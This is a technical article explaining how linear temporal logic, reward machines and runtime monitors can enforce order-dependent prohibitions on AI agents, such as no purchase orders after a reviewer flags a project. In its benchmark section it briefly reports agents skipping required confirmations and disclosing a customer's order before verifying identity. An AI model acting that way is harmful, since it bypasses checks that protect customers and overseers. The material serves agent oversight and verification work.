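# Linear temporal logic and reward machines for prohibitions on sequences of actions

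## Agents, action traces and rules about order

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of steps. Its operators include "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", and a short formula can require one event to come before another or forbid an event once another has happened. Engineers use LTL to specify and verify hardware and software. Reward machines come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A reward machine keeps track of which events have happened and sets the reward accordingly. Researchers can use both LTL and reward machines to state prohibitions for AI agents, particularly those of the form "never do B after A". AI agents are programs that act through software and equipment as well as write text.

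These prohibitions differ from others because A and B may each be harmless on their own. For example, a cash machine may hand out money, but only after the customer has entered a PIN. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) give business examples in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*. A shop's customer-service agent should not ship a product before the payment goes through, and an agent in finance should not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation.

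### One order, two histories

Many software controls check one request at a time. Suppose a laboratory lets an AI agent place purchase orders, and a filter checks each order for an approved supplier, a price under the cap and an item the laboratory may hold. The laboratory then adds a rule that forbids orders for a project after a reviewer flags it. If the agent orders a box of supplies for a project on Monday and a reviewer flags the project on Tuesday, the rule permits Monday's order but forbids an identical one on Wednesday.

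The filter receives the same input on Monday and Wednesday, so it returns the same answer. If it blocks both orders, the laboratory loses a legitimate one, and if it permits both, the forbidden one goes out. Closer inspection does not help, because it could find no difference between the orders. Mathematically, the filter is a function from actions to verdicts, so it gives each action only one verdict, but the rule requires two different verdicts for the same action.

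*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes this argument with a case from software deployment. While diagnosing a fault, an agent may change a program that is due for release or change where user traffic goes, but it may not publish unreviewed code to live users. Either change is allowed alone, but once the agent has made one, it needs a code review before making the other. An allowlist without memory gets the same input whether or not the review took place, so it must return the same decision. Checking only the final state detects the violation too late, after both changes have taken effect.

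Access control researchers call such filters stateless policies. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) defines a stateless policy as one that depends only on what comes with the request: who is asking, for which action, on which resource. Its example is a cap of 10 credits per transfer. Nine transfers of 9 credits each all pass, and a policy with no record of earlier transfers cannot limit their total of 81. A stateful policy can also depend on earlier events.

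A filter on single orders would work if the laboratory stored a "flagged" field in the project's file and attached it to every order. Somebody would still have to set the field when the flag arrives and make sure that nobody, including the agent, quietly resets it. The field is a one-bit memory of the past, so the filter's decision still depends on what happened before the order. A rule about a long history may therefore need very little memory of it.

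*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for AI agents, checks each proposed tool call together with the calls the agent has already made. It permits the new call only if the full sequence is still the beginning of some sequence that the policy allows. On Monday, "approve, order" is such a beginning, but on Wednesday, "approve, order, flag, order" is not.

### Agents that buy and operate

When a language model only gives advice, a person has to act on it, and that person may know about Tuesday's flag. An agent can place the order without involving that person. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes agents as models with planning, memory and external tools that can carry out complex workflows on their own.

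Such agents already work in laboratories. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* presents a shared specification that lets agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms, sequence steps across instruments and adjust settings as results come in. For long or fast jobs, the agent writes the commands into a code file and the devices run without the model reasoning at each step, so checking only the model's messages would miss most of what the equipment does. Experts still need to oversee the agents. For example, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to the model that errors from foaming samples were physical failures, not software bugs. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a similar arrangement, in which an OpenAI model designed and revised real experiments for Ginkgo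 Bioworks's robot-run laboratory.

Agents can also make purchases. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees traded the employees' own belongings for a week, with no human approving any deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic added that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its owner already had, a mistake that only a check of what came before the purchase would reveal. In a research laboratory, buying and experimenting are part of the same sequence of tasks. R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world* lists ordering supplies, setting up notebook entries, running the assay, capturing the data and feeding it into the next round of design.

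An agent can fail in this way without disobeying its user. If it is told to keep a project supplied and the flag arrives as one message among several hundred, it may reorder on schedule, exactly as its user asked. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies failures of this sort, where the instructions are benign, the tools work and nobody is attacking the system. The benchmark contains 596 records of agent runs, averaging 24 steps each, and sorts the failures into five kinds. In procedural failures, the user has authorised the action and the agent is able to perform it, but the agent skips a confirmation or a check, or does not follow a required order of steps. In the paper's example, a user asks for a money transfer and the agent submits it without confirming the recipient's account and the amount.

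Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested agents built on large language models (LLMs) in simulated retail and airline customer service. With no external check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules on tool use 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. Those rules cover more than order, and both models date from 2025, so the figures don't show how often current models break rules about order. In one retail case, a customer wanted to return a camera, and the shop's rules required the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. The agent ran under DynaGuard, a guardrail model that checks outputs against written policies, but it looked up the order straight away and disclosed the details to a person it had not identified. Looking up the order was part of the agent's job, but it should have confirmed the customer's identity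 first.

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that developers should monitor agents differently from chatbots, because the relevant signals may be spread across tool calls, code execution and data access rather than in a single prompt and its response.

### Traces and labels

An *agent* here is a program that repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation. An *action* is anything the agent does outside its own computation, such as submitting a purchase order or starting an instrument. An *observation* is whatever comes back, such as a delivery notice, a sensor reading or a message from a reviewer. The *trace* is the time-ordered record of actions and observations.

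Systems differ in how much they record. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, defines a trace as a finite sequence of tool calls, each recorded with its tool name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. Kamath and colleagues also record the state of the tools, such as which customer an order belongs to, because some rules depend on facts that never appear in the calls.

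A raw trace is too detailed for rules. Nobody wants to write "no orders after a flag" separately for every supplier's web form. Rules therefore refer to *event labels*, true-or-false statements about one step of the trace, such as "an order was placed". A *labelling function* turns the raw record into labels. Reinforcement learning usually writes it as

L : S × A × S → 2^P

where S is the set of states of the world, A the set of actions and P the set of event labels. The function takes the state before a step, the action and the state after it, and returns the labels that are true at that step. The symbol 2^P stands for the set of all subsets of P, so several labels can be true at once, or none.

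Alamdari and colleagues let the labelling function read the whole history of inputs and outputs, because a single message from a language model may reveal only part of what is going on. For example, "Same again, please" can be recognised as an order only from earlier messages. Their labelling functions include unit tests, trained classifiers, human feedback and language models. In *MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks tool-using agents against procedures, the labels come from the tool call and, where necessary, its outcome, so a failed booking need not count as a booking. Labelling functions make mistakes, which can cause a rule to give the wrong result, but for now we assume that the labels are correct.

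Even correct labels can be too coarse. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires labels to preserve enough information about the history to determine the reward. The same condition applies to prohibitions. If the laboratory has no label for "flag", Monday's and Wednesday's labeled histories differ only in how many orders they contain, and no rule over those labels can distinguish orders before the flag from orders after it.

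### Decision processes and machines

Reinforcement learning describes the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. (In access control, "policy" means a set of rules about what to permit; from here on the word has the reinforcement-learning sense.) The *discount factor* is a number above 0 and at most 1 by which a reward is multiplied once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected total of discounted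 rewards.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard form, in which the reward depends on the current state, the action and the next state. This has the same weakness as the filter on single orders. Unless the state contains the flag, the order before the flag and the order after it earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to learn the difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) credits Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove with the first study of rewards that depend on the whole history, called non-Markovian rewards.

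A full history grows without limit, so a practical system needs to store something smaller. A *finite-state machine* has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. It reads a sequence one input at a time, and its current state is its only record of the inputs so far.

### The purchasing and laboratory agent

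One example will serve throughout. An agent buys materials for a single research project and runs the project's laboratory equipment. Seven event labels describe its work:

| Label | True at a step when | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| flag | a reviewer raises a concern about the project | observation |
| clear | a reviewer withdraws the concern | observation |
| approve | a responsible person approves purchasing | observation |
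| order | the agent places an order | action |
| receive | a delivery arrives | observation |
| dispose | the agent disposes of the material it holds | action |
| report | the agent reports to the person in charge | action |

The last column matters for enforcement, since a program that sits between the agent and the world can stop an order but cannot stop a reviewer from raising a flag. The laboratory has three rules:

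- R1: after a flag, no order.
- R2: no order before approval.
- R3: the agent eventually disposes of whatever it receives.

Under R1, a later "clear" does not reopen ordering, although a laboratory might well prefer a milder rule under which it does. A single approval satisfies R2 and covers every later order. Tying each approval to one particular order requires more detailed labels, like those *MENTOR* uses in a travel example, where checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not entitle the agent to book a trip from Toronto to Montreal. R3 sets no deadline.

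Now take this trace, with one label true at each step:

approve, order, receive, flag, order, receive, dispose

The order at step 5 is identical to the order at step 2, with the same supplier, item, quantity and price, so any check on a single action that passes step 2 also passes step 5. The trace breaks R1 at step 5. It satisfies R2 because approval comes before both orders, and R3 because the agent disposes of both deliveries at the last step.

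Moving the flag two places later repairs it:

approve, order, receive, order, receive, flag, dispose

This trace satisfies all three rules, and it contains the same seven events as the other one. An auditor who had a complete list of the events but not their order could not tell the two traces apart.

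## Writing "never do B after A" in linear temporal logic

Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, traces LTL to the philosopher Arthur Prior, who in the 1950s added operators for "sometime in the future" and "sometime in the past" to ordinary logic while working on free will and foreknowledge. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, applied the idea to software. An operating system should run indefinitely, so it has no final output to judge. Its specification has to describe its behavior while it runs, for example that it eventually grants every request.

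Pnueli used only two temporal operators, G ("at this step and every later one") and F ("at this step or some later one"). These are enough to express R1 and R3. One of Pnueli's proof rules has a conclusion of the form G(p → Gq), which means that once p becomes true, q is true from then on. Substituting "flag" for p and "no order" for q gives R1, no order after a flag.

F and G alone cannot express R2, which forbids an order before approval. For example, one endless trace could start with a report and then repeat "approve, order, report", while another starts with a report and then repeats "order, approve, report". Only the first satisfies R2. But at every step of both traces, all three events lie ahead infinitely often, so any formula built from F and G has the same truth value on both. In *The Temporal Logic of Actions*, Lamport (1991) called Pnueli's logic simple and elegant but not expressive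 enough to describe programs completely. Later logics added operators such as "next", "until" and "since".

### Syntax and meaning

The modern grammar of LTL is

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where p is any event label, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", X means "next" and U means "until". A formula is true or false at a particular step of a trace. With steps numbered from 1, the rules are:

- p is true at step i if p is one of the labels of step i.
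- ¬φ is true at step i if φ is false there, and φ ∧ ψ is true if both parts are.
- X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. The other operators are abbreviations:

- φ ∨ ψ ("or") stands for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ).
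- φ → ψ ("if φ, then ψ") stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ, so it is true at any step where φ is false.
- F φ stands for true U φ.
- G φ stands for ¬F ¬φ.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") stands for G φ ∨ (φ U ψ). It requires φ to be true until ψ is, or forever if ψ never is.

The laboratory's three rules become:

- R1: G(flag → G ¬order)
- R2: ¬order W approve
- R3: G(receive → F dispose)

R1 contains two Gs. The outer one looks for a flag at every step, and the inner one forbids orders from that step onwards.

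Suppose a reviewer flags the project, and a manager who has not seen the flag then approves purchasing. The agent places an order, receives it and disposes of it, and nothing else ever happens. The trace is "flag, approve, order, receive, dispose". The table shows whether each part of the rules is true at each step. The table is easiest to fill in from the bottom, because G φ is true at a step exactly when φ is true there and G φ is true at the next step.

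| Step | Label | G ¬order | flag → G ¬order | ¬order W approve | F dispose | receive → F dispose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | false | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | approve | false | true | true | true | true |
| 3 | order | false | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | receive | true | true | true | true | true |
| 5 | dispose | true | true | true | true | true |

R1 requires "flag → G ¬order" to be true at every step. It is false at step 1, so the trace violates R1 regardless of the manager's approval. R3 requires the last column to be true at every step, and it is. If the agent had kept the delivery, F dispose would be false everywhere and R3 would fail at step 4.

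R2 has no G in front, so only its value at step 1 counts. The trace satisfies R2 even though "¬order W approve" is false at step 3. Adding a G would change the rule, because G(¬order W approve) is equivalent to G(order → approve), which permits an order only in a step that also contains an approval. The trace would violate that rule.

### What the English sentence leaves open

"Never order after a flag" could describe several different rules. G includes the present step, so R1 forbids an order in the same step as the flag. If the laboratory wants the ban to start one step later, it can write G(flag → X G ¬order). A trace with an approval at step 1, both a flag and an order at step 2, and nothing afterwards breaks R1 but satisfies the version with X.

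The right choice depends on what one step in the log contains. If each step consists of reading new messages and then acting, the agent had seen the flag when it ordered, and R1 correctly reports a violation. If each step consists of an action and its result, the flag may have been a response to the order, in which case R1 would report a violation even though the agent could not have known about the flag. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) presents a rule language with separate operators for "in the same event" and "at the next event". In its demonstration, each tool call is one time step and only one label can be true at a time, so a flag and an order could never occur in the same step.

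R1's ban is permanent. If a reviewer's "clear" should lift it, the rule becomes

G(flag → (¬order W clear))

The trace "flag, clear, order" breaks R1 but satisfies the milder rule. A new flag starts a new ban, so "flag, clear, flag, order" breaks both rules. The milder rule allows "flag, flag, clear, order", which it may be wrong to allow. If two reviewers raised separate concerns and only one withdrew theirs, the agent has ordered too early, but the labels do not show which concern was cleared.

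A laboratory might describe the milder rule as "no orders between the flag and the clear". Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of ready-made formulas, has one for "between":

G((flag ∧ ¬clear ∧ F clear) → (¬order U clear))

Because of the condition F clear, the ban applies only if a "clear" eventually arrives. If a reviewer flags the project and nobody ever clears the flag, the formula permits the agent to order anyway. Nobody can tell at the time of an order whether it breaks the rule, because that depends on what the reviewer does later. The laboratory needs the version with W, which the catalogue calls "after–until".

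R2 raises a similar issue. If its author writes the ordinary "until" instead of the weak one, ¬order U approve, the formula means

(¬order W approve) ∧ F approve

The strong version requires that approval eventually come. If nobody ever approves purchasing and the agent never orders anything, the trace satisfies R2 but violates the strong version. The agent did nothing wrong, and it could not have complied by itself, because approval comes from a person.

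The strong "until" is appropriate when the awaited event is the agent's own responsibility. *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2023) uses it to specify an agent that cycles through thoughts, actions and observations until it reaches a final thought. The paper takes "next" and "until" from LTL but changes the meaning of "next". Its "next" takes a list and divides the trace into consecutive stretches, one for each item, so a single "next" can cover many steps. A formula can therefore change meaning when it is copied from one system to another.

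Another choice in R2 is whether an approval and an order may occur in the same step. The formula ¬order W approve permits this, because it forbids orders only before the approval. To forbid an order in the same step as the approval, the laboratory can write ¬order W (approve ∧ ¬order).

### Traces that end

The definitions above assume that traces never end, but most agent runs end. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. It has the same syntax as LTL, but G means "at every step from here to the last" and F means "at some step from here to the last". X φ is true at step i only if there is a next step and φ is true there. At the last step, X φ is therefore false for every φ, even when φ is the constant true.

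This causes a problem for the rule that starts the ban one step after the flag, G(flag → X G ¬order). Take the trace "approve, order, flag". The agent stopped as soon as the flag arrived, as the laboratory wanted. But at step 3 the flag is true and X G ¬order is false, because there is no step 4, so the trace violates the formula. If the agent had sent a report after the flag and then stopped, the trace would have satisfied the formula.

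The repair is an operator called *weak next*, written here as N. N φ stands for ¬X ¬φ, "there is no next step at which φ is false". At the last step, X ¬φ is false, so N φ is true. At every other step, N and X mean the same. The corrected rule is

G(flag → N G ¬order)

Another way to avoid the problem is to make the trace endless. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in RAS-Eval, a framework for testing the security of AI agents. They check recorded agent runs with software built for standard LTL, and add a final state that repeats forever with no further events. A flag at the end of the run then has a next step, which contains no order, so the version with X gives the right answer.

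*Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, showed that an ending of this kind can change a formula's answer, contrary to what earlier writers had assumed. The rule with X is one example. R1, R2 and R3 as written above give the same answer with or without the added steps, because the rules do not contain X and the added steps contain no flags, orders or deliveries.

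Some formulas change their meaning more drastically. On an endless trace, G F report requires the agent to keep reporting forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, a formula of this form only requires the event at the last step, so an agent could stay silent for a thousand steps and satisfy it by reporting at the end. For regular reporting, the laboratory has to name the events that require a report, for example with G(order → F report), but even then one report at the end can satisfy the formula for every order.

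LTLf also cannot count in cycles. For example, De Giacomo and Vardi note that no LTLf formula can require a trace to have an even number of steps. For the same reason, LTLf cannot express the rule that every second order needs a countersignature, if other orders may have one too. Their extension, LDLf, can express such rules because it adds regular expressions, which can describe repeating patterns. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied has the same worst-case complexity in both logics.

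### Looking back from the order

R1 starts from the flag and looks ahead. A purchasing system would more naturally start from the order and look back: has there been a flag? The operator O, "once", does this. O φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i or at some earlier step. R1 then becomes

G(order → ¬O flag)

The two formulas are equivalent. G(flag → G ¬order) fails exactly when a flag occurs at some step i and an order occurs at some step j, with i ≤ j. G(order → ¬O flag) fails in exactly the same cases, so every trace, finite or infinite, violates both formulas or neither.

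R2 also has a past-time form, G(order → O approve). If an order is allowed in the same step as the flag, the ban becomes G(order → ¬Y O flag), where Y means "at the previous step" and is false at step 1. This is equivalent to the version with weak next, but the end of the trace cannot cause an error because the formula checks each order only against earlier steps.

The ban that a "clear" lifts needs the operator S, "since". φ S ψ is true at a step if ψ is true there or earlier, and φ has been true at every step after that one, up to and including the present. The rule is

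G(order → ¬(¬clear S (flag ∧ ¬clear)))

In words, no order may take place if there has been a flag and nobody has cleared it since.

Pnueli started from a logic with past operators but dropped them because the future ones were enough. Past operators are still useful for checking agents, and Fu and colleagues include them in their rule language. According to *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, 2020), formulas that only look back can express exactly the same rules as LTLf and take exponentially less computation to turn into finite-state machines. Translating a formula from one form to the other takes a lot of computation, so getting this benefit means writing the rule in past form from the start.

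### Catalogues of recurring rules

Engineers rarely need to invent formulas. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering areas such as communication protocols, operating systems and avionics. It sorted them by *pattern* (what must or must not happen) and by *scope* (the part of the trace in which the rule applies), and 511 of them (92%) fitted one of its patterns.

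| Rule | Pattern and scope | Specifications found |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Absence of an order, after a flag | 12 |
| Ban until cleared | Absence of an order, after a flag until a clear | 9 |
| Ban that applies only if a clear comes | Absence of an order, between a flag and a clear | 18 |
| R2 | Approval precedes order, whole trace | 25 |
| R3 | Disposal responds to receipt, whole trace | 241 |

R3's form was by far the most common, while bans that start with an event were rare. This may reflect the sample more than what organisations need. The specifications came largely from people checking hardware and software, where the main concern is often that a request gets a response. The three researchers, their collaborators and their students supplied 304 of the 555.

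The survey also shows that people differ in how they treat events in the same step. Nearly all specifications that applied to only part of a trace included the step where that part began, as R1 does. For R2's pattern, the formula that Dwyer and colleagues printed requires approval strictly before the order, while the formula on the Specification Patterns website allows both in the same step. Two laboratories using "the precedence pattern" could therefore enforce different rules.

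DECLARE, a language from business process management, provides a similar catalogue. It describes a process through constraints on what may happen, instead of a flowchart that fixes every step, and each constraint corresponds to an LTLf formula. R2 is an example of its *precedence* constraint and R3 of its *response* constraint. R1 is an example of *not succession*, usually written G(A → ¬F B). R1 fits this form because ¬F order means the same as G ¬order. From here on, a *not-succession rule* means a rule like R1, and a *precedence rule* means a rule like R2.

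De Giacomo and colleagues found that every DECLARE pattern except one gives the same answer on a finite trace as on that trace extended with an endless, uneventful ending. A laboratory that sticks to the standard patterns therefore avoids most of the problems with a trace's last step.

### One item, one project or everything

The laboratory's labels were designed for an agent that works on a single project. If the agent buys many items for several projects, "no order after a flag" leaves open which orders the flag forbids. To state the options, the labels need arguments. Let flag(x, p) mean that a reviewer flags item x in project p, and order(x, p) that the agent orders item x for project p. *First-order LTL* adds variables such as x and p, together with ∀, "for every", and ∃, "for some". The three most obvious readings are:

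- Item ban: ∀x ∀p G(flag(x, p) → G ¬∃q order(x, q))
- Project ban: ∀x ∀p G(flag(x, p) → G ¬∃y order(y, p))
- Total ban: ∀x ∀p G(flag(x, p) → G ¬∃y ∃q order(y, q))

The item ban stops orders of the flagged item for any project. The project ban stops all orders for the flagged project. The total ban stops all orders. Suppose a reviewer flags item a in project 1, and the agent then places one more order:

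| Next order | Item ban | Project ban | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item b for project 1 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Item a for project 2 | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Item b for project 2 | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

The item ban and the project ban each forbid an order of actions that the other allows, so neither is stricter, and a laboratory that wants both bans has to write both.

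Ordinary LTL has no variables. If the laboratory knows all its items in advance, it can give each one its own labels and write a separate copy of the rule for each, so 200 items need 200 copies. But if a supplier adds a new item to its catalogue while the agent is working, the existing formulas will have no labels for it.

The laboratory could instead use a single "flag" label and a single "order" label for all items. R1 would then be too strict, because a flag on item a also blocks orders for item b, and R2 would be too lenient, because an approval for item a also permits an order for item b. The ban that a "clear" lifts would also be too lenient. If reviewers flag both items and later clear only b, the agent may order a.

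*MENTOR* has the same problem with travel bookings. One of its rules forbids flights on any route shorter than 500 km:

G(distance_small(x, y) → G ¬booked_flight(x, y))

This is a not-succession rule for the route from x to y. Without the variables, one short route would ban flights on every route.

A program can remove the variables when it checks a finished trace. The trace contains finitely many items, so the program can substitute each one into the formula and check the resulting formulas separately, as *AgentLTL* does. While the agent is still running, the program has to add a copy of the formula for each new item that appears.

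A limit such as "never order more than the approved quantity" compares two numbers, and ordinary LTL has no arithmetic. *MENTOR* therefore uses LTL for the order of tool calls and checks their arguments with a separate solver, a program that determines whether numbers and text can meet a set of conditions.

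## Safety properties and liveness properties

Although their formulas look alike, R1, G(flag → G ¬order), and R3, G(receive → F dispose), differ in whether a log can prove a violation. If the agent orders after a flag, the log contains the exact step at which it broke R1. If the agent never disposes of a delivery, no step in the log proves that it broke R3, because it could still dispose of the delivery later.

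Lamport named these two kinds of rule in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. For example, "if the program stops, its answer is correct" is a safety property, and "the program stops" is a liveness property. Robert Floyd had earlier dealt with these two properties in single-process programs. In a later retrospective, Lamport explained that both ideas had to be generalized because multiprocess programs often run forever.

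### Definitions

"Something will not happen" is too vague to settle difficult cases. Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave exact definitions in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as the set of infinite traces that comply with it. If a program stops, they repeat its final state forever. For the laboratory, this means adding steps in which nothing happens after the last event.

A *bad prefix* of a property is a finite beginning of a trace that no continuation can make compliant. With this term, the definitions are short:

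- P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a bad prefix.
- P is a liveness property if P has no bad prefixes.

In symbols, let σ and τ be endless traces, u a finite trace, and σ[1..i] the first i steps of σ. Then

Safety: for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[1..i]τ ∉ P

Liveness: for every u there is a τ such that uτ ∈ P

Under Alpern and Schneider's definitions, a violation of a safety property must happen at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of actions.

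The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that permits every trace. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, and every trace that violates a safety property has one, so no trace can violate a property that is both. Many rules are neither, as we will see with "until". Both definitions apply to one trace at a time, so they do not cover rules that compare several traces.

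### Classifying the laboratory's rules

**R1, G(flag → G ¬order), is a safety property.** A trace that violates it has a flag at some step i and an order at some step j, with i ≤ j. Every continuation of the trace through step j contains that flag and that order, so the trace through step j is a bad prefix.

**R2 is a safety property.** If a trace violates ¬order W approve, it has an order at some step j and no approval at step j or earlier. The prefix ending at step j is also a bad prefix, because a later approval does not undo the violation.

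**R3 is a liveness property.** Any finite beginning of a trace, however many deliveries it contains, can be continued with one step at which the agent disposes of its material, followed by uneventful steps forever. Every "receive" then has a "dispose" after it, so the full trace satisfies G(receive → F dispose). R3 therefore has no bad prefixes.

R3 is not a safety property, because some traces do violate it. One is a trace with a single delivery and nothing afterwards.

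The two kinds need different proofs, which is why the distinction mattered to Lamport. To prove that a purchasing system obeys R1, an engineer looks for an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. One suitable invariant is "If there has been a flag, the order function is off." An invariant does not help with R3, because a system could preserve it forever without disposing of anything. The engineer instead needs a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of tasks ahead of the disposal in the agent's queue.

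### Every rule has a safety part and a liveness part

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses a topology in which safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, an observation they credit to Gordon Plotkin. The same argument also works with bad prefixes instead of topology.

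For any property P, let S be the set of traces that have no bad prefix of P. Let L be the set of traces that comply with P or have a bad prefix of P.

- *S and L together give P.* A trace that complies with P has no bad prefix, so it belongs to both sets. Conversely, a trace in S has no bad prefix, so it can belong to L only if it complies with P.
- *S is a safety property.* A trace outside S begins with some bad prefix u. Every other trace that begins with u is outside S as well.
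- *L is a liveness property.* Take any finite beginning u. If u is a bad prefix of P, all its continuations are in L. If it is not, at least one continuation complies with P, and that one is in L.

The strong version of the approval rule, ¬order U approve, requires that approval eventually come. It is neither a liveness property nor a safety property. It is not a liveness property because an order at step 1 with no approval is a bad prefix. It is not a safety property because a trace in which nothing ever happens violates it, even though approval could still have come after any finite number of steps. The rule is equivalent to (¬order W approve) ∧ F approve, where the first conjunct, R2, is the safety part and the second is the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider also use "until" as an example and split it in the same way.

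The liveness part is not unique. The construction in the proof gives a weaker one, F(approve ∨ order), because it only has to exclude traces in which neither event ever happens. Combined with R2, it has the same effect as F approve, since R2 allows no order without an approval.

Conjunctions of safety properties are always safety properties, so a laboratory can keep adding rules like R1 and R2 without leaving that class. This is not true of liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is also the conjunction of two liveness properties, as long as there is more than one possible state. Even R1 is, for example:

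(R1 ∨ F G order) ∧ (R1 ∨ F G ¬order)

The agent can extend any finite beginning to satisfy the left half by ordering at every later step, or the right half by never ordering again. Each half is therefore a liveness property. But the agent cannot do both, so it can satisfy the conjunction only by obeying R1. A laboratory that classifies its rules separately may still not know what kind of rule they form together.

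### "Safety" is a technical term

A safety property does not necessarily make anyone safer. For example, G ¬report ("the agent never reports to the person in charge") is a safety property because any report violates it permanently, but it would be a terrible rule for a laboratory. R3 is not a safety property, even though it gets hazardous material out of the building.

An agent that never orders anything satisfies both R1 and R2, because a trace can break either rule only at a step that contains an order. The documentation of P, a language for modelling distributed systems, warns programmers that a system that loses every request and never performs any operation still meets a specification made up only of safety properties.

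In *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, Lamport (2019) treats a halted system as one that repeats its last state forever. By his definition of safety, a system that has not broken a safety property when it halts never will. He considers only properties that do not depend on how many times a state repeats. Prohibitions like R1 and R2 can therefore forbid acts, but they cannot compel an agent to dispose of material or report a problem. To require those actions, the laboratory has to write a duty such as R3.

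Showing that an agent will fulfill a duty requires assumptions that are not needed for prohibitions. According to van Glabbeek and Hofner (2019), no interesting liveness property holds unless we assume progress, roughly that a system does not stop while it can still take a step. To show that an agent will satisfy R3, an engineer has to assume that the agent does not crash, run out of budget or lose its connection to the laboratory.

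Duties can also conflict with prohibitions. Suppose the laboratory wants to preserve material for investigation after a flag and adds a *hold rule*, G(flag → G ¬dispose). The hold rule is a safety property, and R3 has no bad prefixes of its own. But if the trace begins "receive, flag", R3 requires the agent to dispose of the delivery and the hold rule forbids it.

In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) calls specifications without such traps *machine closed*. A safety property S and a liveness property L are machine closed if every finite beginning that complies with S has a continuation that complies with both S and L. A system that complies with S therefore never reaches a point where it can no longer satisfy L without violating S. R1 and R2 together are machine closed with R3, because the agent can always dispose of everything and then stop, and neither prohibition restricts disposal.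 The hold rule and R3 are not machine closed.

One repair is to let a "clear" lift the hold: G(flag → (¬dispose W clear)). The trace "receive, flag" then has a compliant continuation, "clear, dispose". But the definition requires only that such a continuation exist, and this one depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer doesn't clear the flag, the agent is still stuck.

### Three verdicts

A monitor reads the trace while the agent is still running, so it never has the whole of an endless trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that two verdicts are too few for this job. If a monitor can only answer "true" or "false", it has to give one of those answers before the evidence is in. They use three:

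- *violated*, if every continuation of the trace so far violates the rule
- *satisfied*, if every continuation satisfies it
- *undecided*, if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it

A monitor therefore reports a violation exactly when the trace so far is a bad prefix. It reports "satisfied" exactly when the trace so far is a *good prefix*, a finite beginning that no continuation can make non-compliant.

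| Rule | When the monitor reports "violated" | When it reports "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| R1: G(flag → G ¬order) | at the first order after a flag or in the same step | never |
| R2: ¬order W approve | at an order with no approval so far | at the first approval, if no order came earlier |
| ¬order U approve | as for R2 | as for R2 |
| F report | never | at the first report |
| R3: G(receive → F dispose) | never | never |

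R1 never reaches "satisfied", because a flag and then an order could still follow, however well the agent has behaved so far. The best possible result for a permanent ban is that the verdict stays "undecided" forever.

The monitors for R2 and its strong version are identical because the rules differ only on traces in which neither an approval nor an order ever occurs, and no monitor can establish at any finite step that neither will occur. Bauer and colleagues work through a rule of the same form, ¬spawn U init, which forbids a C++ program to start a parallel thread before initialisation has finished. Their monitor has three states, one for each verdict.

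R3 stays undecided after every finite beginning, because any such beginning can be continued with a disposal and then nothing, which satisfies the rule, or with a delivery and then nothing, which violates it. The monitor's output is therefore the same whether the agent disposes of everything within minutes or fills a storeroom over three years.

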